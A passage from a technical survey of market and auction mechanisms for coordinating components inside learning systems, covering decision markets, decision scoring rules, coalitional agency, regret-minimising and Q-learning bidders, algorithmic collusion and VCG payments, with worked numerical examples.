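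### Prices without profits

In the example, the consumer pays 8 for the output, the output layer pays 8 for the hidden values, and the hidden layer pays 8 for the inputs. Money is conserved, but both layers make zero profit. This always happens in a ReLU network without biases (constants that a layer adds to its inputs), because doubling every input doubles every output. A layer with badly chosen weights would also break even, so wealth would not distinguish good layers from bad ones, and bankruptcy could not remove the bad ones.

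A price also measures only the value of a small change. The first hidden unit sells 2 units at a price of 3 and receives 6. Silencing it would lower the output to 1 and the utility from −2 to −12.5, a loss of 10.5. If the target were 4, the output would already be correct and every price would be zero, but silencing that unit would still lower the utility by 4.5. The value of small changes is enough for gradient descent, but a system that decides which neurons to keep needs to estimate what would happen without them.

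*Neuron as an Agent* (Ohsawa, Akuzawa and colleagues, 2018) uses an auction to get estimates closer to this second kind. Its agents pass rewards to one another without a trusted central party, and each maximises its reward minus its costs. Ohsawa and colleagues argue that passing rewards is not enough to make the whole system optimal. They show that adding an auction leads agents to value one another by counterfactual returns, which compare what an agent earns with what it would have earned otherwise. They also treat each unit of a neural network as an agent, and report better performance in one single-agent environment and one multi-agent environment based on a video game.

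### Exact matches and analogies

Gradients equal prices exactly in any differentiable network, just as the biases that balance experts are exact prices in an assignment problem. Small profit-raising steps also match gradient descent exactly, provided that each layer treats prices as fixed. Balduzzi's formula for the weights is exact for his simplified neuron under his assumption, but his picture of the cortex as a market is an analogy, because it relies on usefulness estimates whose error has no known limit. In the neural bucket brigade and the deep market, the parts of a neural network pay one another in internal money, but neither design comes with a proof that these payments lead to good weights.

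*price recursion is the rational theory of reward* tries to add something like wealth to the exact part of the theory, using networks that divide a good among several buyers and shift the shares towards those that pay more. If two buyers each receive half of one unit and value it at 3 and 2 per unit, a step of 0.1 multiplies their shares by e^0.3 and e^0.2. After rescaling, the shares are 0.525 and 0.475. This update is Bayes' rule with revenue in place of the log-likelihood, much like the wealth update in a Kelly market. But the post assumes the rule, and leaves deriving it from traders with limited budgets as an open question.

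## Why forecasts can be traded but actions must be assigned

The designs so far use betting markets to pool forecasts and auctions to decide which component acts. A system could instead use a betting market for both, by having components forecast the result of each action and then taking the action with the best forecast, but this can reward components for false forecasts. The known remedies either make the system act at random some of the time or pay components in a way that resembles an auction.

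### Forecasting a plan and carrying it out

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, explained in 2025 that a component that forecasts a complex plan can profit from predicting any one part of it, but needs control of every part to make the plan happen.

Suppose a robot can fetch a parcel through a left door or a right door, and either plan needs both its wheels and its arm. A component that knows only about the left door's lock can still improve the forecast of whether that door will open. Control is harder to divide, because if one component steers the wheels left while another reaches right with the arm, both plans fail. Averaging a command to steer left with a command to steer right would drive the robot into the wall between the doors.

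The argument is part of Ngo's proposal for coalitional agency, which treats an agent as a coalition of subagents with their own beliefs and goals. Because predicting and controlling are asymmetric, Ngo proposes separate mechanisms: prediction markets for observations, auctions for actions and votes for values. He favours the decision auction for actions, in which the winner gives up the reward it promised and receives the actual one. Active inference, one of his starting points, might suggest using a prediction market for actions too, because this neuroscience theory treats an action as a prediction so firm that the body moves to make it true. Ngo calls the work vague and tentative.

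His argument shows why a single plan needs control of all the parts at once, but not why an auction has to pick that plan. A central program could compare forecasts for complete plans and choose the plan with the best forecast. The objection to using a central program comes from incentives.

### Bets on actions that nobody takes

Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. Each action has its own market, which forecasts what will happen if the system takes that action. The system takes the action with the best predicted outcome and cancels all bets in the other markets, because nobody will find out what the other actions would have led to.

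Suppose the system chooses between A and B by their forecast chance of success. The price for A is 0.7, which is correct. The price for B is 0.3, but one trader knows that B's true chance is 0.6. The market uses the logarithmic scoring rule with *b* = 1. If the trader raises B's price to 0.6, the system still takes A, cancels the bets on B and pays the trader nothing. If the trader raises it to 0.71, the system takes B, and the trader's expected gain is

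0.6 ln(0.71/0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.29/0.7) ≈ 0.16.

An accurate forecast for B would have earned the trader 0.19 if the system had taken B anyway, so exaggerating reduces the trader's earnings by only 0.03. The system's chance of success drops from 0.7 to 0.6.

Attacking A costs the trader even less. The trader can lower A's price to 0.59 and raise B's to its true value of 0.6. The system then takes B and cancels the false bet on A, so the trader keeps the full 0.19. A later trader who knew A's true chance could gain about 0.03 by restoring A's price, so this attack is safest for whoever trades last.

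In these cases the trader promotes an action that the market had underrated, but a trader can also gain by promoting one that the market had overrated. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the report did not change wind's forecast. If the expert reports 1/3 for solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert expects to gain 2/9 under the quadratic scoring rule. The expert wants the company to take the action whose forecast the expert improved most, even if the improvement lowered that action's estimated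 chance of profit.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first formalised the problem in 2010. They showed that a suitable payment can lead a single expert to reveal the best action. But if several experts report in turn and the system always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule makes honest forecasting the best strategy for every expert.

A decision market can also get stuck on a worse option without anyone lying. Demski (2025), in *On Impact Certificates*, points out that betting on an option is unprofitable if the system will probably not choose it, even if the option is very good. Suppose B's true chance is 0.9, its price is still 0.3, and *b* = 100. To lift the price past A's 0.7, a component must risk about 85 units of money. A component with only 50 can raise the price to 0.58. The system then takes A and refunds the bet, so the component has no reason to bet unless it expects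 another to raise the price the rest of the way. Because the system never tries B, it gets no evidence that its forecast for B was wrong.

### Acting at random to keep forecasts honest

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues restore honest forecasting by giving every action some chance of being taken and dividing each trader's score by the probability of the action taken. If the system takes an action only 10% of the time, it multiplies the scores for that action by 10.

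Suppose the system takes the better-looking action with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, then divides the trader's score by the probability of the action it took. If the trader honestly raises the forecast for B to 0.6, the system takes B with probability 0.1, and the trader's expected score is 0.19. If the trader exaggerates to 0.71, the system takes B with probability 0.9, but the expected score falls to 0.16. The probability of taking the action always cancels out of the expected score, so the trader can no longer gain by influencing the choice.

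| What the trader does | Expected gain if the system always takes the best-looking action | Expected gain with random choice and scaled scores |
|---|---|---|
| Raises B to 0.6 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Raises B to 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Raises B to 0.6 and lowers A to 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Chen and colleagues also proved that every rule needs the randomness. Suppose the system never takes B. A trader who believes that B would succeed with probability 0.6 and one who believes 0.9 then face the same payments for any given report, so no payment can give both of them a strict incentive to report different numbers.

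To keep forecasts honest, the system must sometimes take worse actions. With honest forecasts of 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B, choosing B at random one time in ten lowers the chance of success from 0.70 to 0.69. The payments also become very uneven. When the system takes B at a probability of one in ten, the trader gains 6.9 if B succeeds and loses 5.6 if it fails. At a probability of one in a hundred, the figures are 69 and 56. Components need enough wealth to cover such losses, and the market maker's possible loss grows without limit as the smallest probability of choosing an action approaches zero.

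A fixed budget determines how much randomness the system needs when choosing actions. Suppose trading has raised A's price from 0.5 to 0.7 and B's from 0.3 to 0.6. Before dividing by the probability of the action taken, the system would owe ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 if A succeeded and ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.69 if B did. With a budget of 10, it must take A at least 3.4% of the time and B at least 6.9%, so it can take A up to 93.1% of the time. With a budget of 1, the two minimum probabilities add up to more than 100%, so the system cannot keep both possible payouts within budget.

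Chen and colleagues doubt that people would keep to such a scheme. A manager who wants the faster of two developers must be willing to hire the slower one if a random draw selects them, which the paper calls "simply not credible behavior". The objection is weaker inside a learning system, where a program makes the draw. Many such systems already act at random to explore, and bandit algorithms such as Exp4 also divide what they observe by the probability of the action they chose. But the system will still occasionally take a bad action, which may be unacceptable if the harm is permanent.

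According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), traders only have to trust that every action has some chance of being chosen; they do not need to know the exact probabilities. A random draw is not always necessary. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), all participants report at the same time, without seeing each other's reports, so each is unsure what the system will do. Under certain conditions on their shared prior beliefs, this uncertainty replaces the random draw.

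Components that learn by trial and error may also fail to discover the manipulation. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated decision markets in which the traders were learning agents. When the rule always chose the action that looked best, a single agent's strategy depended on its starting parameters. In most runs its reports were close to those under the random rule, but in others it learned to understate selected forecasts. This is somewhat reassuring for a designer using simple learners, though a better learner might discover the manipulation more often.

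Components can still have reasons to mislead when scores are scaled. A component that trades more than once can bluff, as in an ordinary prediction market. A component may also gain from the action itself. If carrying out B would earn it 0.5, it will give up 0.03 in forecasting score to get B chosen. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, studies experts with such interests and adds payments that compensate them when the decision is not the one they prefer. To set these payments, the designer must know how much each component would gain from each decision.

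### Paying with a share of the reward

The system can avoid random choice by asking an expert only for a recommendation, following it, and paying according to the result. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out which payments make an expert recommend the best action and forecast its outcome honestly.

An ordinary scoring rule fails here because some actions are easier to forecast than others. Suppose the best action has four equally likely outcomes, while another always leads to the same bad outcome. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecast earns 1/4 on average for the first action and 1 for the second, so the expert recommends the bad action. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the payment can strictly reward honesty about the expected reward of the recommended action, but not about the probability of a particular outcome or how much the reward varies.

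The payments that work all amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and each share pays out the reward. The price per share starts at zero and rises steadily, reaching *q* once the expert has bought *q* shares. An expert that reports an expected reward of *m* buys *m* shares for a total of *m*²/2. With the same actions as before, its expected profit is as follows.

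| Recommendation | Reported expected reward | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| A, which succeeds with probability 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.245 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| B, which succeeds with probability 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.180 |
| B | 0.71 | 0.174 |

The expert buys until the price of the next small fraction of a share equals its expected value, so the expected reward can be inferred from the number of shares it buys. Owning shares also gives the expert an incentive to make that reward as high as possible. Share prices must be the same for every action, or the expert might recommend a worse action because its shares are cheaper. The winner of a decision auction is in a similar position, since it holds one whole share and paid its own bid for it.

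When there are several experts, none may sell shares it does not own, because it could then profit from a bad result. In a prediction market, by contrast, a trader who expects failure does something useful by betting on it. Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that the system cannot in general pay experts according to how much they changed its decision, the way Hanson's scoring rule pays for changes to a forecast. If two pieces of evidence imply the same expected reward, the experts who hold them must expect the same pay, even if one piece changes the decision and the other does not. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting the number of shares in advance, according to how valuable each expert's information is likely to be.

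The restriction loosens if different components recommend actions and forecast results. In one example, the first of two experts sometimes knows the best action, and the system then always follows its advice. The second expert can't change that decision, so the system can safely use an ordinary scoring rule to pay it for forecasting the result. A designer who needs detailed forecasts could divide components in the same way. The scheme of Chen and colleagues provides full forecasts for every action, including those the system rarely takes, but it requires the system to choose actions randomly and make large payments.

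### Optimists, and certificates without a judge

Demski compares decision markets with a simple decision auction, in which the system later judges how well the chosen action went and pays the winning bidder accordingly. Unlike a prediction market, where winners can take their money from losers, this auction needs a source of money for the payout.

Optimistic bidders tend to win the auction. Suppose B succeeds with probability 0.6, and ten components bid their estimates, which are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8. The highest bid averages 0.76, and it beats a correct bid of 0.7 for A in 94% of auctions. But buyers who overpay for B lose money on average, and the system observes another result for B each time B wins. Demski concludes that prediction markets might be too cautious to learn, and that decision auctions might experiment too much but will learn.

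Impact certificates remove the judge who decides how well the action went. Someone who has done useful work, such as distributing mosquito nets, issues a certificate for the right to the credit. A philanthropist buys the certificate and may resell it. In Demski's preferred version, the issuer receives a percentage of the price difference at each sale, which makes the first price less important. People who heard the idea from Demski asked where the value comes from, and whether buyers are just hoping to resell to a bigger fool. Demski answers that people buy things for many reasons besides making money, but admits that a robust market would need cultural acceptance.

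The sceptics' question is harder to answer for internal money. Components in a Hayek machine also earn what the next buyer pays, but that chain of payments ends in a reward from outside the system. A chain of certificate sales has no outside reward at its end, and a component has no use for the credit unless the designer gives it one. Certificates also cannot reflect harm, as Demski acknowledges, so buyers may ignore the risk that an action does more damage than good.

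### Values have no outcome to settle on

All the auctions in earlier sections take the reward as given. But components may disagree about what the system should count as a reward, and no later observation can show which of them was right. Ngo concludes that prediction markets cannot help with values and that components should vote on them instead.

Ngo points to a random ballot, which Toby Newberry and Toby Ord proposed for decisions under moral uncertainty. Each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Suppose two components have half the votes each, and each one's favourite option is worth 1 to it and 0 to the other. If they vote for their favourites, each gets 0.5 on average. If both vote for a compromise worth 0.7 to each, both get 0.7. But if only one keeps to the deal, the other gets 0.85 on average, so something has to enforce the bargain. He also notes that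 bargaining encourages components to start from extreme positions to win concessions.

Adding up the components' values is an unreliable way to choose an action because their units are arbitrary. Suppose a robot's battery module rates going left at 5 and going right at 3, while its delivery module rates left at 1 and right at 2. Left has the higher total, 6 to 5. Multiplying all the delivery module's rewards by 10 would not change what that module does when it acts alone, but it would give right the higher total, 23 to 15. Sooraj Bhat, Charles Isbell and Michael Mateas raised this problem in 2006 for reinforcement-learning systems made of modules with different goals. They drew on Arrow's theorem from social choice theory, which shows that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a few modest conditions of fairness and consistency. They derived a similar impossibility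 for combining modules and suggested that the programmer state the trade-offs explicitly.

An auction has the same problem, because a module whose rewards are larger numbers makes larger bids. The Hayek machine and Economy of Minds avoid this only because every component's income ultimately comes from one reward. A designer could give modules with different goals equal allowances of internal money to bid with. The units of their rewards would then no longer affect the bids, but the allowances would determine how much each goal counts, and the designer would have no outcome to check the allowances against.

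*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) weakens the claim that a market needs an external outcome. It proposes a market that rewards participants for submitting evidence along with their beliefs, and that can settle on that evidence if no outside result is available. This could extend trading to questions whose answers nobody can ever observe. For questions about values, though, the components would first have to agree on what counts as evidence, which may be part of what they disagree about.

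### Betting influence on forecasts

Components can't bet on whose values are correct, but they can stake their influence on forecasts. Andrew Critch's work on negotiable reinforcement learning derives such bets from an efficient agreement between parties with different beliefs. An agreement is efficient if no other plan would be better for one party, by its own beliefs, without being worse for the other. A plan of this kind maximises

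*w*₁ × E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂ × E₂[*U*₂],

where *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the parties' utilities, each expectation uses that party's own beliefs, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights they agreed on. Before an observation *o*, each party cares about what the system would do after *o* only in proportion to the probability *P*ᵢ(*o*) that it gives to *o*. The best plan for that case therefore uses the weights *w*₁*P*₁(*o*) and *w*₂*P*₂(*o*).

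This is the wealth update of a Kelly market. Each party accepts it because, by its own forecast, it expects to gain weight. With the forecasts of 0.8 and 0.4 from the earlier betting example, each expects its weight to rise from 0.50 to 0.58. Ngo takes this as evidence that rational parties who bargain over how to decide would end up with some kind of prediction market.

Accurate forecasts do not make a party's values any better. If one party keeps forecasting better than the other, the system will eventually serve that party's goals almost exclusively. The other party agreed to the arrangement because it expected to win the bets, and it will have a motive to back out once it starts losing.

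Ngo has also sketched a system in which components use a single balance to earn money from accurate predictions and successful actions, and to spend it on control, computation and votes about what to reward. Readers raised two objections. A component that controls actions could create disorder that only it can predict, then profit from its forecasts. And a rich component could vote to reward something easy that it already does well, and so stay rich. Ngo answered the second objection by saying that other components would bid up the price of those easy actions, and that extra spending on votes should bring diminishing returns. He also suggested that people do fall into such loops, for instance in cults, so a model of the mind need not rule them out.

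### Does a coalition need a special theory?

Ngo presents coalitional agency as an alternative to expected-utility maximisation, the standard theory in which an agent has one set of beliefs and one utility function. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, under some plausible assumptions, if several such agents merge into another such agent, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. Ngo considers this too rigid. For example, if Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get, the merged agent would give all the cake to Alice, give it all to Bob, or not care who gets it.

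One reply is that Alice and Bob can both gain from a merged agent that doesn't care which of them gets cake. Suppose a cake costs 1 to supply to one of them and 2 to the other, with equal chances of either being the cheaper to supply, and the budget is 12. If the budget is split evenly, Alice gets either 6 or 3 cakes, an average of 4.5. If the agent spends everything on whoever is cheaper to supply, she gets either 12 or none, an average of 6, and Bob does equally well. Ngo answered that both would have a motive to misreport their costs, that the loser would want to break the deal, and that an outsider could tilt it by subsidising one person's cake.

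According to a more general reply, any efficient merger is already an expected-utility maximiser. On a plot of the expected utilities that Alice and Bob could get from every possible agreement, the efficient agreements lie on the outer edge. This edge never bends inwards, because Alice and Bob can also toss coins to choose between agreements. Every point on it therefore maximises some weighted sum of their two utilities. The merged agent maximises that sum where the edge is curved, but where it is flat, a coin toss may decide which of several such agents they become.

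This is correct if the two parties have the same beliefs, know each other's utilities and can bind themselves to the agreement. Critch's result shows that when their beliefs differ, the weights change with each observation, so the merged agent does not keep maximising the same weighted sum. Ngo's objections concern the other two conditions. The reply is stronger inside a learning system, where a designer can make agreements between components binding, but the designer may still be unable to read what a trained component values. The reply also describes how an ideal merger would behave without giving a procedure for finding the weights. Markets, auctions and votes are candidates for that procedure.

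Other replies questioned the division into three mechanisms. According to one, a single agent could consult other computations and do what their coalition would endorse, so the coalition need not be built into the agent's structure. Another used Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's version of decision theory, which can represent preferences with two probability-like measures, ordinary probability and "shouldness". An event's expected utility is its shouldness divided by its probability, so an event with a probability of 0.4 and a shouldness of 0.6 has an expected utility of 1.5. One market could then price beliefs, and another of the same kind could price values. The market for values would not be a prediction market, though, according to that reply, because its contracts could settle only on what the coalition eventually came to accept.

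### What a price means in each design

| Design | What is traded | What settles it | What a price means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices for capacity | Units of memory, processor time or expert capacity | Demand meeting capacity | The value of a little more capacity |
| Kelly market or market maker | Contracts on an event | The observed outcome | A pooled probability |
| Logical induction | Shares in mathematical claims | A proof or refutation, if there is one | A degree of belief that no efficient trader can exploit |
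| First-price chain (Hayek machine, Economy of Minds) | Control of the next step | Reward plus the next winner's bid | What the winner stakes on the value of acting |
| Second-price chain with duplicates | Control of the next step | Reward plus the price of the next state | An estimate of the action value, if the copies bid truthfully |
| Decision auction | The right to choose an option | The reward received | A promised reward |
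| Decision market with random choice | Forecasts for every action | The outcome of the action taken, with scores scaled by its probability | The chance of success if the system takes that action |
| Decision scoring rule | Shares in the reward | The reward received | The expected reward of the recommended action |
| Gradients as prices | Small changes in a network's internal values | The training loss | The effect of a small change on the loss |
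| Impact certificates | Credit for past work | Nothing final, only the next sale | What the next buyer will pay |
| Votes on values | Votes, if components may bargain over them | No outcome | No price; a share of the votes measures influence |

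## When components that learn to bid reach a good outcome

Chang and colleagues proved that a chain of second-price auctions has a good equilibrium, but whether components that adjust their bids by trial and error reach it depends on how they learn. The Hayek machine and Economy of Minds are instead based on the claim that bankruptcy and copying can produce good bids, given enough good newcomers, even if no component ever adjusts its own bid.

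### Incentives when the designer writes every component

Incentives matter because the designer doesn't know what each turn is worth and lets some other process set the bids according to profit. A designer who did know could write the correct bids into the components and would not need an auction.

Fixed components can't adjust their bids, so selection has to remove the ones that bid badly. Suppose a turn is worth 10 to a component that always bids 12, and the highest rival bid is 8. In a first-price auction, the component loses 2 each time it wins and eventually goes bankrupt. In a second-price auction, it pays 8 and gains 2, so selection doesn't remove it. The first-price rule therefore suits fixed components better, since they can't respond to its incentive to bid low.

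The designer of a system with learning components decides what they learn. A component could learn to estimate its income from winning and be built to bid exactly that estimate. It could not shade its bid under any payment rule, and the system would amount to ordinary value estimation with one estimator per action. Components that learn to raise their own profit, like those of Chang and colleagues, can shade their bids, so the outcome depends on the payment rule and on how the learning algorithms affect one another.

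### Bidders that minimise regret

*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies a long series of auctions in which people each tell a software agent what an item is worth and let it bid for them. The agents use multiplicative weights, a close relative of the Weighted Majority algorithm, to make a bid more likely if it would have done well in past rounds. They learn what every possible bid would have earned, and they cannot bid above the value they were given.

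In a second-price auction with values of 1 and 0.5, truthful bidding would give a price of 0.5. In the simulation, the average price was about 0.27. The agent with the higher value soon learned to bid above 0.5, so its rival lost every auction. From then on, all the rival's bids earned nothing, so learning didn't favor any of them and they stayed spread between 0 and 0.5. The winner's bids spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, because they all won at the same price.

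The right component wins, but in a chain of auctions the component that sold the turn would, on average, receive less than the turn is worth. For a turn worth 1, it would receive an average of 0.75 if the system paid it the winning bid and 0.27 if the system paid it the second-highest bid. Duplicate components should help, because a component cannot permanently outbid a rival that values the turn equally.

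The low price also gives people a reason to mislead their own agents. Someone who values the item at 0.4 and faces a rival who values it at 0.5 always loses if they report 0.4 to their agent. If they report 1, they win at an average price of about 0.27 and gain 0.13 per auction, although the rival values the item more. The same could happen inside a learning system if evolution tuned each bidding algorithm's reward scale, because exaggerated scales would bring higher profits.

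In first-price auctions with the same values, the higher-value agent learned to win at a price close to 0.5, and it was best to report values truthfully to the agents. Kolumbus and Nisan proved this for "mean-based" algorithms, provided that play converges. These algorithms rarely choose an action whose average past payoff is clearly worse than another's.

Low regret alone does not guarantee a competitive price. In one example, two bidders with values of 1 always make the same bid, and a coin toss decides who wins. They bid 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 equally often, and each gains 0.271 per auction on average. Either would earn slightly less by switching to the best fixed bid.

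| Fixed bid | Share of auctions won | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1/4 | 0.248 |
| 0.47 | 1/2 | 0.265 |
| 0.65 | 3/4 | 0.263 |
| 0.74 | all | 0.260 |

Neither bidder has any regret, yet the average price is 0.46, when competition should bring it close to 1. Economists call a pattern of bids that leaves no bidder with regret a coarse correlated equilibrium.

### Q-learners and low bids

*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In its simulations, two Q-learners, each with a value of 1 for the item, chose among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95 in a million auctions. Over 1,000 runs, the average price was 0.95 in second-price auctions and 0.24 in first-price auctions.

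Each Q-learner stores one number per bid, an estimate of present and future gains with a discount factor of 0.99. It updates only the estimate for the bid it just made. Suppose both bid 0.30, so each gains 0.35 per auction on average. If one tries 0.35, it wins every time and gains 0.65. The other starts losing and eventually moves to 0.35 too, which leaves each with 0.325. Both still have a higher estimate stored for 0.30, so they tend to drift back to that bid.

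In a first-price auction, a winner gains by lowering its bid to just above its rival's, which pulls bids down. A second-price winner has no such reason to bid less. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations for this difference. Second-price auctions stayed competitive when the learners tried only neighbouring bids, and when they started from low bids but explored enough. When the researchers added an artificial push towards low bids, second-price auctions often ended up with low prices too.

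The two studies' results differ partly because the learners received different feedback. When Banchio and Skrzypacz told the learners the lowest bid that would have won, they could update their estimates for all bids, as multiplicative weights does. For example, a bidder could see that 0.30 would have earned nothing against 0.35. First-price bids then rose close to the competitive level. The second-price results differ because Kolumbus and Nisan gave the agents unequal values, which let one agent shut the other out and stop the losing agent from learning.

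The low first-price bids also depend on details of the algorithm. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) found that they depend on the initial estimates, and that bids are significantly higher when a Q-learner faces Exp3, a bandit algorithm that keeps choosing at random. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2023) varied many settings at once. The payment rule made almost no difference to Q-learners with constant values. Second-price auctions raised more revenue with contextual bandits, which base their bids on observed features, while first-price auctions raised more with algorithms that spread a fixed budget over many auctions. The number of bidders mattered more than the learning settings, changing revenue by about 11% for Q-learners and 29% for one type of bandit. A designer may therefore gain more from adding bidders than from tuning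 learning rates.

### Proofs of convergence since 2025

For bidders that use online gradient ascent, *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin, 2026) removes the condition that play must settle down. These bidders shift probability towards bids with higher expected payoffs. If the two highest values are 100 and 60, the average value created approaches 100 and the average price approaches 60. Only the two bidders with the highest values have to learn this way, as long as the others never bid above their values.

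Earlier proofs for simple learning algorithms assumed that several bidders tied for the highest value. For example, *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) cites a proof that mean-based learners with fixed values reach a Nash equilibrium in first-price auctions when at least two of them share the highest value. Such a tie would be a coincidence in most markets, but designers of a learning system can create one by duplicating components.

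*Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (Ipsen and Skoulakis, 2026) studies how long learning takes when bidders meet a stricter standard based on swap regret, which measures what a bidder would have gained by replacing every use of one bid with another. The pattern with bids of 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 fails this standard because a bidder gains 0.135 on average when it bids 0.73 but would have gained 0.26 by bidding 0.74 instead. With *k* bid levels, the average price comes within about 3/*k* + ε of the second-highest value after a number of rounds proportional to *k*⁵/ε². For 100 levels and an ε of 0.01, that is 10¹⁴ rounds, ignoring constant factors, although convergence was faster in the paper's experiments.

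These proofs assume that the item's value to each bidder stays fixed. In a chain of auctions, the value of a turn depends on the price in the next auction, which changes while later components learn. The guarantee is also weaker when values vary and each bidder knows only its own. *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (2026) notes that in this case, for some distributions of values, bidders with low regret can still end up far from the competitive outcome, no matter how small the step between allowed bids.

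Budgets create another difficulty. Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026), in *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding*, studied second-price bidders that multiply their values by an adjustable factor to stay within a budget. They proved that no efficient procedure, even one that coordinates the factors centrally, can guarantee every bidder both low regret and a balanced budget, unless a class of equilibrium problems that experts believe to be hard can be solved efficiently. In simulations with only three bidders, two common families of algorithms kept cycling, and every bidder's regret grew in proportion to the number of auctions.

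A designer cares more about the total result than about each component's regret, and the known results for the total are better. Yang and colleagues cite a proof by Gaitonde and colleagues that gradient-based budget algorithms achieve at least half the best possible total value, when each bidder's value is capped at what it can afford. Yang and colleagues also show that large swings in a bidder's factor imply high regret, so a designer can treat them as a warning sign.

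### Collusion without an agreement

Low bids can persist because learners come to expect that competing will lower their later payoffs. Most of the evidence comes from sellers that set prices. In a well-known simulation by Calvano and colleagues, two Q-learners captured about 70% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. Nisan and Zerah (2026) start from this result in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* and prove that a large class of learners ends up near the competitive price in the same type of market.

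These learners almost never repeat an action that did worse than some single alternative in nearly every past round. The class includes multiplicative weights, fictitious play (which responds to the rivals' past average) and all algorithms with low swap regret. Low ordinary regret is not enough, and Nisan and Zerah construct learners with low ordinary regret that settle on arbitrarily high prices. Q-learners fall outside the class because they count future payoffs. If a price cut has led to a price war before, a Q-learner may avoid cutting again, even though the cut would raise its immediate profit.

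Short-sightedness can therefore be an advantage in a component. Chang and colleagues' components learn only from immediate payoffs, which removes one route to collusion. But Nisan and Zerah's theorem covers a pricing game with two sellers, not a chain of auctions.

Exploration also affects which equilibrium emerges. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) studies players who test their beliefs about one another and explore less when they are doing well. The worst-off player is then the most likely to disturb the current arrangement, so learning favours equilibria in which the worst-off player does as well as possible. When firms that choose how much to produce are patient enough and observe one another well enough, every long-run outcome is collusive.

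The same rule could work against a system's goal. If one equilibrium gives two components 4 each and another gives them 9 and 3, the rule selects the first, even though its total is 8 and the other's is 12. Wang and Wu show that giving players different exploration rules can change which equilibrium is selected, so a designer has some control over the outcome.

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms with limited experimentation can lock in prices above the competitive level, and gives a lower bound on the probability that this happens. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026), simulated bidders sustained such prices mainly when the network limited how much power could flow, but the paper describes its results as a warning and not conclusive.

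### Two components that are worth nothing apart

Paying one winner at a time can divide credit badly even when the bids are perfect. Suppose one component writes a database query and another interprets the result. Together they earn a reward of 1, and either alone earns 0. A component's marginal contribution is the system's reward with it minus the reward without it, which is 1 for each. Paying each component its marginal contribution costs 2, so the designer has to create 1 unit of money per task, and money is not conserved.

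Duplicate components cause the opposite problem. If either of two components could earn the reward of 1 alone, removing one leaves the reward unchanged, so both contributions are 0 and neither component receives any of it.

A chain of auctions conserves money, but how it splits the reward depends on competition between components. If only one component can interpret the result, it can buy the turn for almost nothing and keep nearly the whole reward. If two components can interpret it, they bid the price up to 1, the full reward, and the component that wrote the query gets everything. Writing the query and interpreting the result are equally necessary in both cases. The Shapley value would give each step half the reward, because each component completes the pair in one of the two possible orders.

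If two components must act at the same moment and the system sells their turns separately, neither can bid safely. A component that pays 0.4 for its turn loses the money if its partner fails to win the other turn, so the auction needs to accept bids on combinations of turns.

### Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price auction to such combinations. Each component reports its value for every possible allocation, and the system chooses the allocation with the highest total. Each component then pays

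(the best total for the others if it were absent) − (the others' total in the chosen allocation).

After paying, a component is left with exactly its marginal contribution to the total value. Its report affects its payment only by changing the allocation, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy.

Suppose component A needs two memory blocks and gains 6 from having both, while B and C need one block each and gain 5 and 4. The system gives the blocks to B and C, for a total gain of 9. Without B, the others could gain at most 6. With B present, they gain 4, so B pays the difference of 2. By the same calculation, C pays 6 − 5 = 1.

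Truthful reporting is the best strategy for each component acting alone, but a pair can gain by misreporting together. B and C already pay only 3 for blocks that were worth 6 to A. If each really gained only 2 from a block, A should win. But if both reported 6, they would win and pay nothing, because neither would appear to reduce the total value available to the others. The system would then create a value of 4 when it could have created 6.

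When components supply work, VCG payments can also exceed the reward. Suppose the reward is 1 and the query and its interpretation each cost 0.3 to produce, leaving a surplus of 0.4. The mechanism pays each component the reward minus the other's cost, 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so each keeps the whole surplus of 0.4 after its own cost. The payments total 1.4, and the designer has to cover the 0.4 that exceeds the reward.

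### Difference rewards

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed a related payment for learning components, which they called the wonderful life utility. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* explains it as the change in the system's result if a component "had never existed". Researchers now usually call it a difference reward:

*D*ᵢ = *G*(all actions) − *G*(all actions, with component *i*'s replaced by a default),

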